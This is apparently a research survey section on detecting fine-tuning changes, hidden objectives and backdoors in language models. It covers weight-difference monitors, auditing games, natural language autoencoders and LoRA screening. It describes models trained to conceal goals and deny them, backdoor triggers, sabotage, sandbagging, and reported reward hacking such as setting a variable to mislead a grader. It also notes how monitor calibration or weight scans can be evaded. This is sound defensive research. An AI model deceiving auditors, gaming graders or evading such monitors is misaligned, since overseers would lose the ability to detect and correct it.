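Ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow changes, because a rare, small shift contributes little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term to the loss. If $a$ and $b$ are the base and fine-tuned activations, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(b-a) - (D_{\text{fine-tuned}} - D_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

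where the matrices $D$ hold the two models' decoder directions and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the latents reserved for differences. These make up 80% of the dictionary, and the shared latents can't help to reduce this term. The training data include answers from both models to randomly chosen prompts, because the models are more likely to differ on text that one of them wrote.

In each of ten model organisms, the researchers steered with the three latents that had the most lopsided decoder lengths. They report that this consistently found latents that caused the trained behaviour. In a model with a false belief about an abortion vote in Kansas, one of the latents was active on words such as "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". The method did better than earlier dictionaries and matched raw activation differences.

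Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens, so it is a modest result that it matches a simple average over five tokens from each of 10,000 texts. Its training data also include the fine-tuning data by default, although Kassem and colleagues say that leaving them out doesn't change the results qualitatively. The ten organisms are narrow kinds that leave strong traces, so they may be too easy to show what the dictionary adds.

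A dictionary should have an advantage when fine-tuning has made several changes, because it can assign them to different latents, while an average combines them. An average over random text should also miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Neither comparison has settled whether these advantages matter in practice. For a model fine-tuned on a single subject, it makes sense to look at the average first.

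Some changes are easier to find without looking inside the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One has a language model list differences between paired answers and group them. The other passes the answers through a third model with an SAE and compares how often each latent is active. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model described behaviour in more general terms. For example, when a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language model method found more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens.

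Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful recommendations, but only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that this assumption never appeared in the answers they had collected. A method that examines activations or weights might have detected it, but they didn't test one.

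### Monitoring with the weight difference

Weight Watch, the method of Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, starts from the weights. It subtracts each of the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads the direction $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$, as a weight component does, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. Zhong and Raghunathan assume that the largest terms correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. For each layer, they take the 20 largest terms from the attention output matrix and the 20 largest from the MLP output matrix, which gives 40 write directions.

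The method then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. During use, the monitor flags a text if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges, then widens that range to include the new value. The method requires no labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour.

The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more normal text. After $n-1$ normal texts, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The true rate may be much lower, because one unusual text often falls outside several ranges at once.

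Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They also tested it on models that had unlearned a subject, where the monitor had to flag questions about that subject. The table gives the share of these prompts and questions that the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| What fine-tuning did | Texts flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
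|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors added by fine-tuning all weights, three kinds | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor added through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge with RMU | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breakers, which suppress harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

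The 67% comes from one LoRA backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Those words were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. The result was much better with different trigger words, and the other four backdoors reached 100%.

An operator can also remove a flagged direction $u_i$ from the activation $a$ by replacing $a$ with $a - (a\cdot u_i)\,u_i$. On the RMU model, steering along the directions restored 77% of the original score on hazardous biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions. This is further evidence that RMU hides knowledge instead of deleting it, and this time finding the directions required no examples of the hidden knowledge.

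On the five models with poisoned feedback, Weight Watch flagged at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts. A baseline that measures the size of the activation difference between the two models caught from 11.5% to 97.4%, at a false positive rate of 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that an SAE can't have a latent for a trigger absent from its training data. That is plausible, but they didn't compare their monitor with a difference SAE or with the averaged differences that reveal narrow fine-tuning.

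Weight Watch uses both weights and activations, so it doesn't fit the usual division of tasks. It is in effect a set of linear probes on the activations, with directions taken from the weight difference between the base and fine-tuned models instead of from labels.

### Auditing with the same directions

The same directions can help describe what fine-tuning changed. The behaviour has to appear somewhere in the calibration texts, because an auditor interprets a direction by reading the texts with the highest and lowest similarities to it. This kind of audit won't find a backdoor if no text contains its trigger, whereas a monitor works best when its calibration texts don't contain the trigger. Reading a trigger from the weights themselves is a harder problem.

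Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that were most extreme along each direction. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, compared with one or two for the others. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

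OLMo's training data are public, which made it possible to check the method's findings against them. About 0.1% of a sample concerned Midjourney, so the method had picked up a very small part of the data. But between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sample was political, and no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Alternatively, the method may have missed the change. A count of directions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

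Methods that subtract weights need two models with the same architecture, but crosscoders don't. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, using 100 million pairs of activations on matching tokens for each comparison. The method would suit someone who wants to compare a new model with an unrelated one they already trust.

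### Why learned weight components might help

None of these studies uses learned weight components. In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues called decomposing weight differences a promising direction, and Cao and colleagues, who proposed ASPD, left what they call parameter diffing to future work. So far, the approach is supported only by argument, without experimental results.

The singular value decomposition can mix separate behaviours because its directions must be at right angles to each other. For example, fine-tuning might add two behaviours that read perpendicular directions of equal length but write $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The decomposition would return the write directions $(0.89,0.45)$ and $(0.45,-0.89)$, which mix both behaviours because they are proportional to the sum and difference of the true directions. Learned components don't have to be at right angles, and the penalty on causal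 importance would favour separating the two behaviours if they occur on different texts.

Decomposing a base model and its fine-tune separately and comparing the results probably wouldn't work well. VPD's components vary so much with the random seed that many apparent differences between the models would come from training the decompositions. Decomposing the weight difference $\Delta W$ directly should avoid this, because everything the two models share cancels out before the decomposition is trained. The problem should also be smaller, particularly for LoRA. A rank-16 update has at most 16 singular directions per matrix, though it could need more than 16 components if several behaviours share those directions.

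Scale is another obstacle, because the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is far smaller than the model organisms in the diffing studies, which have at least a billion parameters. An initial experiment could fine-tune that small model on two known behaviours, mix in enough ordinary text to avoid leaving easily detected traces, and decompose the weight difference. The components would have to separate the two behaviours better than singular vectors and a difference SAE do, and deleting one component from the fine-tuned model should remove one behaviour and leave the other.

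## Auditing a model for hidden objectives and backdoors

In an alignment audit, researchers search a model for unintended behaviour without knowing what they will find. Model diffing narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, but it needs the original model, which an auditor may not have. Ordinary tests may also miss the problem. A model with a hidden objective can act on it in many conversations and deny it when asked. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token triggers.

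Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real model, so researchers test auditing methods with auditing games. One team trains a problem into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

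*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its pretraining text included documents about a fabricated academic paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which are the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as never advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to find the motive that connects these habits, not just list them. The motive is to exploit what the model knows about the reward models' errors.

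Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the win rates may be somewhat inflated.

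According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fabricated documents. They worry that the successful SAE was only a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. A developer who has that text can search it directly. In a later version of the game, agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they spent most of their effort there.

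An SAE also takes time to train. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors didn't try SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much work. The researchers examined SAE latents after the game and found some of the most active ones suspicious, but disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped. Latents from SAEs trained on different models generally can't be compared, so the auditors would have had little to judge a model's latents against.

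### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text instead of splitting it into latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

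$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

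In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the auditing game, with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general data that didn't include the fabricated documents. Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of audits, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

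The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connects them. It didn't reliably help agents, whether or not they had the training data. When agents succeeded with the NLA, they typically got the model to show one of its habits, then read descriptions that identified the habit as a known bias of reward models.

The NLA had an advantage because both of its halves began as copies of a model trained on the fabricated documents. An auditor who has the weights could do the same, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it suggests that the NLA succeeded partly by extracting information the model already contained. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which it had undervalued. They calibrated the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded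 by hand, then used it unchanged for all the runs.

Even with the NLA, at least 85% of the audits without training data failed. The choice of layer also affected the results. An NLA trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model described some of the habits but never mentioned reward models.

NLA descriptions can also contain invented details. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. An auditor can check a claim like that against the text, but can't do the same for a claim about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur on several tokens. Because an SAE's encoder is simple, it has less room to add information that the activation doesn't contain.

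NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### AuditBench

A single model is a narrow basis for ranking tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

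Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and the other half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model to resist confessing, half with examples of good denials and the rest with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat with the model and submit up to ten guesses. The table gives the success rate over all 56 models for the settings that have a reported overall rate.

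| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
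| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools get a model to reproduce its training data outside its usual role as an assistant. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditing agent to find the favouritism.

SAE latents provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of model, though they clearly helped with one model that had learned from documents to criticise AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, after seeing latents for AI governance and regulation. The two best tools for this model, neither of which uses the model's internals, reached 15 of 16.

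Sometimes the agent didn't use evidence that the SAE gave it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found related weaknesses in ten AI agents that were asked to find the best latent for each of 20 named concepts. An audit is harder than this task because nobody tells the agent which concept to look for. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. The agents were good at finding latents that detect a concept but much worse at finding ones that steer the model towards it, and they often misread their own measurements.

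Some of this may improve with better agents, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. The SAE might also do better in a different set-up. The tool showed latents from 50 general prompts, so it would have shown little sign of a behaviour that none of those prompts involved. Goodfire had also published the SAE for the ordinary Llama model, so it had not been trained on the documents or conversations that taught the hidden behaviours.

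The training method strongly affected how well every tool worked. Average success was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the first group, tools that examine the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. All these models were narrowly fine-tuned, which leaves unusually clear traces, so a problem that arose during ordinary training may well be harder to find.

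### Latents in audits of released models

According to Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, the alignment assessment used SAE latents and attribution graphs, which estimate how latents contribute to a particular output. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises similar methods used on Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the latents that affected its output. These included latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

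Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used latents to check an explanation for an odd behaviour they had already noticed in Opus 4.6. When they asked the model a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492, it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a latent for 92 on the calculator's result.

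NLAs produced more new findings. During training, Mythos Preview used a macro (a small reusable piece of code) after being told not to, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader. They also suggested that, on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, Claude suspected it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's true belief, but the measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

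Successful audits of real models can't show how much the audits missed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's whole auditing procedure on models with known problems. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, and the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing.

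### Latents and backdoors

Dictionaries can explain a backdoor well once somebody knows the trigger. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran clean and backdoored models on the same inputs with and without the trigger. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had these average strengths:

| Model | Input without trigger | Input with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.4 |
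| Backdoored | 0.4 | 14.1 |

The SAE came from Google DeepMind's published set for Gemma 2, so a dictionary can have a latent that responds to a backdoor absent from its training. Setting such latents back to normal values reduced the attack's success rate to at most 10.8% in most tests where the attacker had changed the labels of training examples, and to at most 15.4% in most tests where the labels were left correct. When the labels were correct, the backdoor relied more on latents that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, which makes them harder to separate from the rest of the model.

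But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger sees only the left-hand column, where the two models look almost the same. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an attempt to find unknown triggers with SAEs. The attempt worked on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

A backdoor is in the weights whether or not anyone types its trigger. Khilar's method searches the weights for the trigger without running the suspect model. It needs the original model and at least five harmless fine-tunes of that model.

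The idea is that a model trained to watch for a certain word must have changed how its early layers react to that word. Let $\Delta W$ be the suspect's weights minus those of a trusted model, for a matrix that reads the residual stream. Let $x(k)$ be the input this matrix would receive for token $k$, which Khilar measures by running the original model. The raw score for the token is

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\,x(k)\|$$

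averaged over the related matrices in the same layer. By itself this score is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning changes the reaction to some tokens more than others. The raw scores of two unrelated harmless fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in harmless fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Suppose one token has a raw score of 10 and usually scores 9.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 3 but usually scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their values of $z$ are 1 and 10, so the second token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across several early layers and reports the top token that is made of letters and has at least three of them.

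The backdoored models in the test answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a trigger. When it did, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so detecting an unusual prefix wasn't enough to identify the trigger.

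This is an impressive result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the test was easy in some ways. The trigger appeared in one in eight training prompts, the models learned only one simple task, and none had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. That detector only classifies models as clean or backdoored, so naming triggers may not get harder in the same way. A trainer who anticipates the method can also defeat it.

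The method also doesn't find the part of the model that carries out the backdoor, so, as with facts, finding a trace in the weights isn't enough to know what to edit. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working on 97% of prompts with the trigger. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first.

An auditor can still use the token by testing likely phrases that contain it. In six models, deleting the token from prompts reduced the attack's success from 100% to an average of 5%. An edit that stopped early layers from reading it reduced success to 10%. In a larger set of models, one pass of fine-tuning on clean data, a more obvious remedy, left the attack's success at 99%.

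Khilar didn't compare the method with any that run the suspected model. Khilar reports that the best of those detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. Weight Watch also starts from weight differences, but it raises an alarm only when a trigger appears while the model is in use.

### Screening LoRA adapters

People share LoRA updates, or adapters, through sites such as Hugging Face, and running every one on test prompts would be slow. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) classifies adapters by the shape of the weight change. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response is a simple rule, so it may put most of the change into a single direction.

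For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the update. Two of their five statistics are the share of the largest value and the entropy:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}$$

An update with singular values 9, 0.5 and 0.5 has $E = 0.9$ and $H = 0.39$, while one with 4, 3 and 3 has $E = 0.4$ and $H = 1.09$. The first looks more like a backdoor. The other statistics are the update's largest singular value, its overall size, and a measure of how many extreme entries it has. A logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers into a score.

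The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It had been trained on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each model, and the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, so these results don't show whether it would recognise a new kind of attack. The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. With no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a site with 10,000 harmless adapters would have about 600 false alarms. The score contains no information about the trigger, so somebody would have to investigate each alarm by other means.

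This detector and Khilar's method show that auditors can learn something from weight differences. Neither uses parameter decomposition, so they don't show that learned weight components would be better.

### Whether weight components would reveal a dormant mechanism

The definition of VPD suggests that weight components would not solve the trigger problem. A complete decomposition of the weights has to include a backdoor, but an auditor might still not find it by reading through the components. This is an inference from how the method works, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

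If nothing in the text used to train the decomposition sets off the backdoor, removing the backdoor's weights never changes the output on that text. Their causal importance is then zero throughout training, and the training objective does not reward isolating them in a readable form.

The backdoor's weights must still end up in either the components or the residual. The earlier matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(3,0)$. If $(0,1)$ occurs only when the trigger is present, the second operation could stay in the residual, but that would add $3^2 = 9$ to VPD's penalty. A separate component with $u = (3,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$ avoids that penalty and adds nothing to the penalty on importance. The decomposition would then isolate the backdoor perfectly, but the component would have no useful label because no training text would show what it does.

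When a model has several dormant operations, the decomposition may not put them in separate components. If neither operation in the earlier matrix ever affects the output, the data provides no basis for preferring a split with one operation per component over one that mixes them.

A backdoor could also end up inside a component that looks ordinary. Suppose the matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and the trigger input $(0,1)$ to $(0,5)$. A single component with $u = (0,1)$ and $v = (2,5)$ then reproduces the matrix exactly. On the training texts, the component only maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, so its label describes only that mapping. This could happen if a trigger activates a behavior the model already has, such as agreeing with the user.

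VPD's main run left about 29,000 components unused. Many of these may be close to zero, and others may hold leftovers from the model's random starting weights. An auditor would have to find a backdoor among them without example texts. The auditor could use Khilar's approach to calculate which tokens would activate each read direction most strongly. The auditor could also delete every component that is never important on trusted text, which might remove a backdoor without the auditor having to find it. Deletion wouldn't work on a backdoor that shares a component with an ordinary operation.

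ASPD is probably less suitable because it has no penalty on the residual and could leave out an operation that no training text uses.

The argument applies less to hidden objectives that affect ordinary behaviour. The model in Anthropic's game puts chocolate in recipes, so the weights responsible should be important on texts about cooking. Components might help show that many odd habits depend on the same weights. But AuditBench's main models are about a thousand times the size of the one VPD's designers decomposed, so nobody can yet fairly compare components with the tools in that benchmark.

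Researchers could test the dormant case on VPD's 67-million-parameter model by training a backdoor into it and decomposing the backdoored model several times, with the trigger absent from the decomposition's training text, present in a handful of texts, or common. For each decomposition, they would locate the backdoor by deleting the components and the residual one at a time and measuring whether the trigger still worked. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would then try to pick out the responsible components, with Khilar's score and a random choice of components as baselines. If the auditor succeeds only when the trigger was in the training text, weight components have the same blind spot as dictionaries. If the auditor also succeeds when the trigger was absent, weight components don't share that blind spot, and the case for auditing with them becomes much stronger.
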